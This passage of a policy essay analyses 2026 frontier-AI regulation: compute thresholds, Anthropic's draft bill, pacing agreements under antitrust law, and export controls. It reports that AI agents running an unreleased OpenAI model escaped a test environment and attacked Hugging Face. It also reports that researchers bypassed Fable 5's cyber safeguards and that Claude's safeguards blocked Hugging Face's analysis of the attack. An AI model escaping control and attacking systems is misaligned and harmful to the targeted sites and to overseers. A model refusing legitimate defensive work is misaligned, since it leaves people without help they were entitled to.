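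His more specific complaint concerns a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn of 2026. It would treat a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual calculations a computer performs. Leading models now take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that smaller developers would struggle to absorb the expense. Sacks also thinks that a start-up adapting someone else's open-weight model would "presumably" take on the full set of duties, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*

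Eric Miller, a technology adviser, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only rich companies can afford independent testing, and that limits on open models would push businesses towards paid services such as Anthropic's.

Most of the actual rules combine a compute threshold with a test of the developer's size.

| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Size test |
|---|---|---|
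| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Heaviest duties above $500m in revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Heaviest duties above $500m in revenue |
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | 10²⁶ FLOP | None for basic duties; top tier has thresholds of $5bn and $10bn |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Over $500m in AI revenue or $1bn in AI research spending |

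DeepSeek's V3 gives a rough idea of what it costs to reach these thresholds. Its final training run took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost about $5 million. At the same efficiency, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $15 million and 10²⁶ about $150 million. A company with $50 million in sales could raise $15 million from investors, so a 10²⁵ threshold with no test of company size could apply to it, but it would rarely spend $150 million on a training run.

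The state laws give little support to the charge that Anthropic backs regulation to burden small rivals. Anthropic supported the California and New York laws and a similar one in Illinois, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential* by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. These laws spare small rivals the heaviest duties. The Republican White House nevertheless opposed a Utah bill with the same thresholds, which then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

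Sacks's objection applies better to the EU rule because that rule covers developers regardless of revenue. Its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was near the frontier when Europe adopted it. But European guidelines ease the burden on start-ups that adapt existing models. A start-up generally becomes responsible for a modified model only if its changes use more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

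Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out the June framework, including its size test. The dispute over the October draft depends on whether Anthropic kept that test. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the June proposals, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), while Sacks says it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Sacks would have a good case if the test were dropped, but if it was kept, a start-up with $50 million in sales would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion on AI research.

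A fixed compute threshold also reaches more companies as chips get cheaper. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise its thresholds, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. Anthropic proposes a yearly review and an eventual move to thresholds based on what a model can do, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. Capability thresholds make sense for safety, but they could cover smaller developers as dangerous capabilities become cheaper to build, unless the law keeps a size test.

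### The opposite complaint about Anthropic's bill

Safety advocates think the October draft is too weak. It would let the government block a model only if a catastrophe was imminent, meaning damage above $1 billion or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The cause would also have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

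The draft would also let developers pay their own evaluators, who would not need a licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome checks at the lowest price. Such checks would neither improve safety much nor add much to rivals' costs.

Hashim argues more convincingly that Anthropic wanted to protect itself from the federal government, which in June had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The draft would require the court to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer. This is still self-interest, and even a form of capture, but it works by limiting regulation rather than making it expensive for competitors.

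Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the company's draft bill as an attempt to balance emergency powers against the risk of their abuse. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi quotes his promise to rewrite the clauses that override state law. Cimino also said the company was looking for ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators.

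### Amodei's November proposals

On 30 November Amodei asked for much stricter legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles:

- Developers would assess risks before they train or internally use a new frontier model, as well as before they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
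- Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's.
- Developers would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- An agency could block models whose capabilities had outrun their safeguards, even without an imminent danger.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes Amodei's assurance that the regulation Anthropic supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Critics found his timing suspicious, but for opposite reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. OhmyNews noted in December that Google was catching up. The content of the proposals is a better test of a company's motives than their timing, since a company can have a selfish reason to ask for a slowdown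 whether it is ahead or falling behind.

The waiting period would probably slow Anthropic more than most developers. METR found in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Without AI's contribution, the pace would be about 1.2 times the earlier one. A waiting period would slow the company less than losing that contribution entirely, because older models could keep working during it. METR's estimate is uncertain, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

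If every American developer waited equally long, their order would change little, but Chinese developers would not have to wait, and a 90-day delay would use up three-quarters of a four-month lead. Amodei therefore also wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, and act against distillation. These measures have a security purpose, but they would also weaken the cheap followers that hold down Anthropic's prices. They fit the theory of raising rivals' costs better than does a compute threshold that might apply to a few start-ups.

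Investors didn't seem to expect a loss. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors may have thought that the rules would help Anthropic, or that Congress would never pass them, but one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which.

Three federal bills now offer a better test of Anthropic's intentions. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

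| Bill | Who would test models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

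All three leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's essay, and would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Bullock doubts that Anthropic will support a strong bill, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". If Anthropic lobbied seriously for the SAFE AI Act, that would be good evidence that he is wrong. It has the means, having spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

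### Copying good practices

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

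The spread of safety policies fits this account. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so competition was not the only pressure on them.

Embedded evaluators are a newer example. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic promised them employee-like access in September 2026, and OpenAI then made a similar commitment. He adds that neither has fully delivered it, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. The government is pushing in the same direction here too. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December.

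Customers sometimes reward a company for restricting how its AI is used. Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude may have helped it gain users, though its television advertisements could also explain the growth. But the limits also led the Trump administration to ban Anthropic from the Pentagon, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Competitors are most likely to copy practices that cost little, such as publishing a safety report, which takes some staff time. Delaying a model costs far more. Anthropic earns about $8 billion in six weeks, so if a new model would raise sales by 10%, a six-week delay costs roughly $800 million in revenue. Few companies would pay that much to impress recruits. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the weeks before Amodei's essay, and Anthropic itself released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

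Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. He also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, so he asks Congress to make the expensive practices compulsory.

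## Agreements to slow development and antitrust law

Congress may take years to pass the rules Amodei wants, or may never pass them. Developers could instead agree among themselves to slow down, and in 2026 the leaders of several companies said they favoured a slower pace. But an agreement between competitors to hold back their products can violate US antitrust law, even if its purpose is safety.

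### What the companies promised and did

Anthropic's research institute wrote in *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms. They would also need rules for what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

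In July about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped a test environment. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI paused some training and briefly stopped work on its next model, Astra. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

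Late in July more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped word the letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

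*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) called for a slowdown in three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work on its premises, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek similar limits with China and other authoritarian states. The agreement between developers might require the US government to waive antitrust rules, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

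Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expressed support within hours. President Trump dismissed the idea, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*.

| Party | What it said | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promised evaluators employee-like access; would slow down if others verifiably did | Began work with evaluators; delayed its next frontier training run by at least six weeks |
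| OpenAI | Agreed on pacing; promised evaluators the same access | Paused some work after the July attack; proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis expressed support | Joined safety talks with the other two; kept releasing Gemini 4 models |
| SpaceX/xAI | Musk called Amodei "right" | Kept building data centres |
| US government | Trump rejected a slowdown | Took steps towards an incident hotline with China; backed outside evaluators |

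Anthropic's delay is the biggest sacrifice among these steps, but it is only partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue, though dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to safety and security. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The three-company talks appear to concern safety cooperation more than a joint slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

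### The slowdown as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The table shows what each would earn, in billions of dollars a year, minus its expected losses from accidents. A's figure comes first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 10, 10 | 2, 13 |
| A races | 13, 2 | 5, 5 |

A earns more by racing, whatever B does. If B slows, A earns $13 billion by racing and $10 billion by slowing. If B races, A earns $5 billion by racing and $2 billion by slowing. B is in the same position, so both race and each earns $5 billion, although each could have earned $10 billion if both had slowed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

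The dilemma depends on how much a developer earns by racing alone:

10 + G − L

Here G is the extra profit a developer makes from getting ahead, and L is the extra loss it expects from accidents if it races. In the table G is 7 and L is 4. If G were only 2, because followers would soon catch up, racing alone would pay $8 billion. If the other payoffs stayed the same, A would prefer to slow down if B did, and to race only if B raced. This is an assurance game, in which each developer would slow down if it were sure enough that the other would too.

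If A thinks B will slow down with probability q, slowing is the better choice when

10q + 2(1 − q) > 8q + 5(1 − q)

This holds when q is above 60%. Verification can solve an assurance game simply by showing each developer that the other has slowed.

In the prisoner's dilemma, that knowledge isn't enough, because A would race even if it were certain that B had slowed. Verification helps only if each developer also threatens to start racing again when the other cheats. Suppose B detects A's cheating with probability d, soon enough to stop A from gaining a lead. A then expects to earn

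13(1 − d) + 5d = 13 − 8d

Cheating pays less than the $10 billion from slowing down if the chance of detection, d, is above 37.5%. Monitoring can therefore miss much of the cheating and still work, as long as it catches the rest quickly.

It is hard to tell which game the developers are playing. L includes only a developer's own losses, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Two companies can therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even when the public would be far better off if both slowed down. In the contest framing, G also includes the value of a better chance of finishing first, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely.

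The companies' statements don't show which game they are in. Anthropic's June promise is consistent with an assurance game, but Anthropic warns in the same essay that a company has an "enormous" incentive to cheat quietly, because it could inherit the lead. In both games A earns more when B slows down, so A has a reason to call for a slowdown whatever it plans to do itself. A costly delay is therefore better evidence of a company's intentions than its public statements.

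Fast monitoring will be difficult, since training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Amodei sees embedded evaluators as the way to verify promises, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also expects that evaluators who earn a fraction of an Anthropic engineer's salary will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. A law that required evaluators to report to a regulator would address the lack of government authority but not the evaluators' incentive to seek those jobs.

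The real game also has more than two players. If Chinese developers keep racing, American ones have more to lose by slowing down. China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

### How one agreement can be both a safety measure and a cartel

The first payoff table could also describe a cartel, in which companies agree to produce less so that they can charge more. Each member gains if all hold back, but each is tempted to cheat. In a safety agreement, the extra $5 billion comes from fewer accidents, which also helps the public, while in a cartel it comes from charging customers higher prices or from savings on research that the companies no longer have to do to keep up with each other.

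A slowdown could have both effects. The OECD's index of quality-adjusted prices has roughly halved each year since early 2024. If the whole fall came from new models, a six-month delay by every developer would leave customers paying about 41% more for a given level of performance than without the delay. The actual increase would be smaller because developers also keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. Courts know that the companies' good intentions would not spare customers this increase.

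### How US law would treat a pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the legal researcher Felstead (2026) explains how Section 1 would apply to an agreement among AI developers to pause development.

A court would first ask whether an agreement exists. A company that decides by itself to delay a model, as Anthropic did in November, has not made an agreement, even if it acts under public pressure.

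If competitors have agreed, the court decides how closely to examine their reasons. It condemns a few kinds of agreement automatically, or "per se", including price-fixing and limits on output, because they nearly always harm competition. A joint promise to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like a limit on output, and under the per se rule the companies could not argue that it made anyone safer.

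Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs benefits to competition against harms. The Supreme Court sometimes uses this test even for limits on output. In 1984 it applied the test to the NCAA's limits on televised football because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some things, but it still struck the limits down.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", since Congress had decided that competition serves the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought the product.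 But a company's lawyers would have to rely on that prediction before any court had ruled.

The legal risk of a pause also depends on its design. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stop work on it, and that the others stop work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, and highest if the companies make a formal agreement. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product.

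Based on the game, binding promises, monitoring and penalties for cheating would make a pause hold, but they are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement under antitrust law.

Companies might be cautious even if they expected to win an antitrust case, because the penalties for losing are large. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so an agreement that cost customers $2 billion could cost its members $6 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government has decided not to.

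### Permission and exemptions

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned agreement. A favourable letter would reassure developers, but it doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that from 2000 until 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines accepting that competitors sometimes need to work together. They have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines. Felstead wants the agencies to specify when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason.

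Congress can offer firmer protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses if the partners notify the government. Holland & Knight says the act would protect pacing agreements only partly. One reason is that it generally excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the joint project, as a pause would.

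A newer proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Bloomberg reported that it had become part of the annual defence bill. The proposal would help companies warn one another, which is different from letting them agree to stop training.

Felstead favors a law that requires developers to stop at specified levels of capability. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. A law would also cover developers that refuse to join a voluntary pact.

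### How European law differs

The EU has no exact equivalent of the per se rule. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but in principle any such agreement is allowed if the companies prove that it meets four conditions. It must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place.

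AI developers could therefore at least present their safety evidence in Europe, though they might still lose. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The case differs from an AI pause because that agreement left the air dirtier, but it shows that the Commission can treat a joint limit on technical progress as a cartel even when the companies have not fixed prices.

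### Cooperation without a slowdown

Much safety cooperation falls well within antitrust limits. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and six large companies share some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that the company's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no antitrust waiver.

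On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data secret. While testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in methods that protect the internet. They told the US government, withheld the details, and said they would move their systems to safer methods by mid-2027. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

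Joint statements like the one Anthropic and OpenAI made about cryptography are rare, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). It shows that the two companies can cooperate when both would suffer from a leak and neither has to give up sales, but it is poor evidence that they could agree to slow down. AFP cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency asked them to suspend their cryptography research, and they appear to have continued. They argue in the statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which is also a common argument against pausing AI.

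### The cartel objection

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that a slowdown would mainly benefit the companies that ask for it. Developers lose money because each has to spend heavily to keep up with the others. If they all slowed down together, each could spend less without fear that a rival would overtake it.

The article compares Amodei's plan to two episodes in American history. During the Depression, General Electric's president, Gerard Swope, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high, and his plan helped inspire the National Recovery Administration. Railway cartels lobbied for a rule requiring companies to publish their rates, because secret discounts were undermining the agreed prices. The article likens embedded evaluators to those published rates because both let members of an agreement detect cheating.

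The railway comparison is partly fair, because in the game above a 37.5% chance of detection sustains a cartel as well as it sustains a safety agreement. But the railways' published rates revealed prices, while evaluators would look at training and safeguards. Developers could still undercut one another on every model they already sell, as OpenAI did last summer.

The savings would also arrive slowly, because Anthropic can avoid very little of what it owes under its compute contracts over the next year. It could save something by buying less short-term capacity. But a company that mainly wanted to cut spending would hardly have signed those contracts.

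The article's argument about Chinese open models is stronger. If a deal with China also slowed the developers behind the leaders, American developers would face less pressure to keep prices low. Open models are also useful for safety. Claude's safeguards prevented Hugging Face from using it to analyse the July attack, so the company used GLM, an open Chinese model.

### The objection to an exemption

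Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks in the meantime. PYMNTS reports in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies also question whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

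Lehane's remark gives this objection some support. If companies can already discuss safety, a waiver is useful mainly for things the law might now forbid. Amodei described his request as "a narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. But *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes it as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, which is a much larger request.

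Felstead gives the best reply to the charge that any antitrust exemption must be a trick. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but also the one that companies' lawyers have most reason to advise against. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption either, and suggests a narrow one with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. Much therefore depends on the wording. An exemption for sharing warnings carries little risk. For limits on training, a law is safer than a waiver because the public can see the limits and the companies don't set them.

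### Terms that would make the difference

| Term | Suits a safety agreement | Suits a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| What companies limit | Training or internal use of models above a stated capability | Prices, customers or sales of existing models |
| Who checks | Outsiders who report to a regulator | The companies, by exchanging their plans |
| Who can take part | Any developer that meets published conditions | Companies that the members choose |
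| When it ends | On a set date, or when models pass stated safety tests | When the members decide |

Amodei's plan does well on the first term because it would limit capabilities, not prices. It is less settled on the other terms. His November essay gives no figures for the capability thresholds. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a reason to please Anthropic. An evaluator that worked inside several developers could also pass one developer's plans to another, so it would need strict rules on what it may disclose.

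Open entry may be the hardest term for a cartel to accept. If a pause stops only models beyond the present frontier, followers can keep training until they reach it. Followers lag by about four months on general capability, so a four-month pause could erase most of the leaders' advantage, and with it their ability to charge more. If the leaders instead insisted that followers stop where they are, the agreement would protect their lead as well as the public.

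## National governments: export controls, licensing and the case for a race

Many of the trailing developers that a pause would have to hold back are Chinese, and an agreement among American companies can't bind them. The US government can at least restrict the chips they buy. In 2026 it also began to decide who could use the newest American models.

### How a state turns a bottleneck into leverage

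The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that trade gives one country power over another if the other needs the trade more. As Akimitsu summarises the idea, a large state steers commerce towards smaller partners and then exploits their dependence. Let ℓ be what the buyer would lose in each year without the product, and T the number of years it would need to replace the supplier. To keep its supply, the buyer would accept any demand that costs it less than

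ℓ × T

Suppose a country sells a metal for $200 million a year to a neighbour whose factories earn $5 billion a year from it, and the neighbour would need three years to find another source. An embargo would cost the neighbour $15 billion and the seller only $600 million, so the seller can demand a great deal. If the neighbour built spare capacity that cut the wait to six months, an embargo would cost it only $2.5 billion. A country that uses its leverage gives its customers a reason to build that capacity.

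In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea from pairs of countries to networks. A state with legal authority over a central point in a network can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Export licensing can do both, because the government can refuse a licence and a company that applies for one has to say who wants its chips.

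### What the chip controls achieved

A state can use a bottleneck in another country if it can persuade that country to help. The most advanced chipmaking machines are Dutch, and the first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to keep them out of China (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee). In October 2022 the Biden administration added much broader limits on advanced chips and equipment.

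Chhabra, head of national security at Anthropic, said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and were produced in perhaps a hundred times the quantity. Anthropic benefits when Chinese developers are short of chips, but Chhabra based these estimates on testimony by US officials. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

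Despite US export controls, Chinese models trail American ones by only about four months on general capability. Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to the talent of Chinese researchers, but also to distillation and evasion of the controls. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. When Anthropic published its paper in May, the controls didn't cover this practice because they applied to the sale of chips, not their use over the internet.

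*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), offers another explanation. Knowledge about AI spreads through papers, recruitment and access to rivals' models, while advanced lithography depends on factories and practical skills that competitors have failed to copy for decades. If so, the controls would limit China's computing capacity more than the quality of its best models, and the figures so far fit that view. Anthropic thinks closing the loopholes could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. This forecast is doubtful if Chinese developers keep up mainly through ideas, which customs checks cannot stop.

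The rules on sales have since become looser than Anthropic wanted. In December 2025, Chhabra praised the government for keeping Nvidia's Blackwell chips from China and asked it to keep out the older H200 as well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the government allowed H200 sales to China under conditions. Amodei supports the MATCH and OVERWATCH bills, which would tighten the controls and were still before Congress in June.

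### China's mineral licences

China's strongest position in the AI supply chain is in minerals. It produces 99% of the world's gallium, and the price outside China rose sharply after it restricted exports in 2023 and 2024, but this hardly changed the cost of a chip. The 2024 ban threatened AI developers less than China's share of production suggests, because it applied to the United States, while factories in Taiwan make nearly all leading chips.

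The restrictions also encouraged other countries to produce gallium. Akimitsu lists new recovery projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States, none of which needs a new mine. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and recover almost none of the gallium in it, so they can add recovery equipment to existing plants. China will have less leverage over gallium as these projects start producing.

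Rare earths give China more lasting leverage. It processes 90% of the world's supply, and magnets made without rare earths are only about a tenth as strong. Chhabra warned the Senate of a bargain in which the United States supplies advanced technology in exchange for Chinese licences for minerals and magnets. Under such a bargain, a country vulnerable to losing its supply of magnets may have to make concessions on chips, even if its position in chips is much stronger.

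### Washington's actions towards its own developers

In the first half of 2026, the US government moved from disputes over its own AI purchases to decisions about who else could have the technology.

| Date in 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| March | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| May | President Trump withdraws an order on reviewing new models, hours before the signing ceremony |
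| 2 June | Trump signs a revised order with a voluntary review |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit how the military could use Claude, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. Officials usually reserve that label for foreign adversaries. The designation led to litigation that was still under way in August. During the same period, the Commerce Department kept an agreement with Anthropic to test its models before release.

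The June order followed months of debate about mandatory checks. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to the legal website Just Security. The order instead invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they share it with trusted partners. A classified test determines which models qualify. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the public may wait longer than 30 days, because the partners' trial comes after the government's access. The order also states that it creates no licensing requirement.

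Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to stop a product that was already on sale. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and reportedly gave it as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone.

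Anthropic argued that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and coordinate on future models. Anthropic may supply Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions, only to approved American organisations.

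### Why one analyst calls this licensing

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that developers now need a licence in practice, meaning the government's permission to sell their models. The government sees the models early, influences who gets access first and signals when a public launch may go ahead. The action against Anthropic showed what could happen to a company that refused. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news".

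Suppose waiting two weeks for approval costs a developer $100 million, and a forced shutdown would cost it $1 billion. Refusing to wait makes sense only if the chance of a shutdown is below 10%. Few companies would have put the chance that low after 12 June, even though the order described participation as voluntary.

Just Security argued in June that courts would quickly block mandatory licensing imposed without a law, but this offers little protection if companies comply instead of suing. A formal licence would give developers published criteria and a way to appeal, which they now lack. The government reportedly completed its framework in early August but had still not published it in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The Atlantic Council proposes that Congress require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before any shutdown and make emergency orders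 expire after 30 days.

The government's treatment of Fable 5 fits ordinary product safety better than a contest. It restored foreign access once Anthropic accepted security conditions, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to keep the capability from other countries. The limit on Mythos 5 is closer to a contest, because it keeps the less restricted model in American hands. Punishment is also a possible motive. Given the Pentagon dispute, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether the government was acting for safety or trying to punish a company that the administration disliked.

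### Many companies, two countries

If governments can decide when developers release their models, it makes sense to measure concentration by country as well as by company. Akimitsu's concentration index for frontier-model releases has stayed near 500 when measured by company, but when measured by country it rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026.

Both can be true at once. If 20 developers each release 5% of the models, the company index is

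20 × 5² = 500

If half of them are American and half Chinese, the country index is

50² + 50² = 5,000

The 2026 figure is fragile because it covers only 23 models. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would produce it. If the second country had released two of the leader's 16 models, the index would be 4,934. The last full year is a better guide. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones 68, which gives

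48.2² + 41.5² ≈ 4,045

The other 17 models could add about 110 points at most, so concentration by country rose between 2023 and 2025, though less than the 2026 figure suggests.

A count of releases gives a minor variant the same weight as a company's best model, and it leaves out models that developers use only internally. China released more models than the United States in 2025 but didn't have the most capable ones. The country index also treats all of a country's developers as one actor, which is reasonable only if the government directs them. Even then, the government can't withdraw an open-weight model that people abroad have already downloaded. The index therefore shows where developers build models, but it is weak evidence of which state could use them to put pressure on another.

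### What the two governments and Anthropic want

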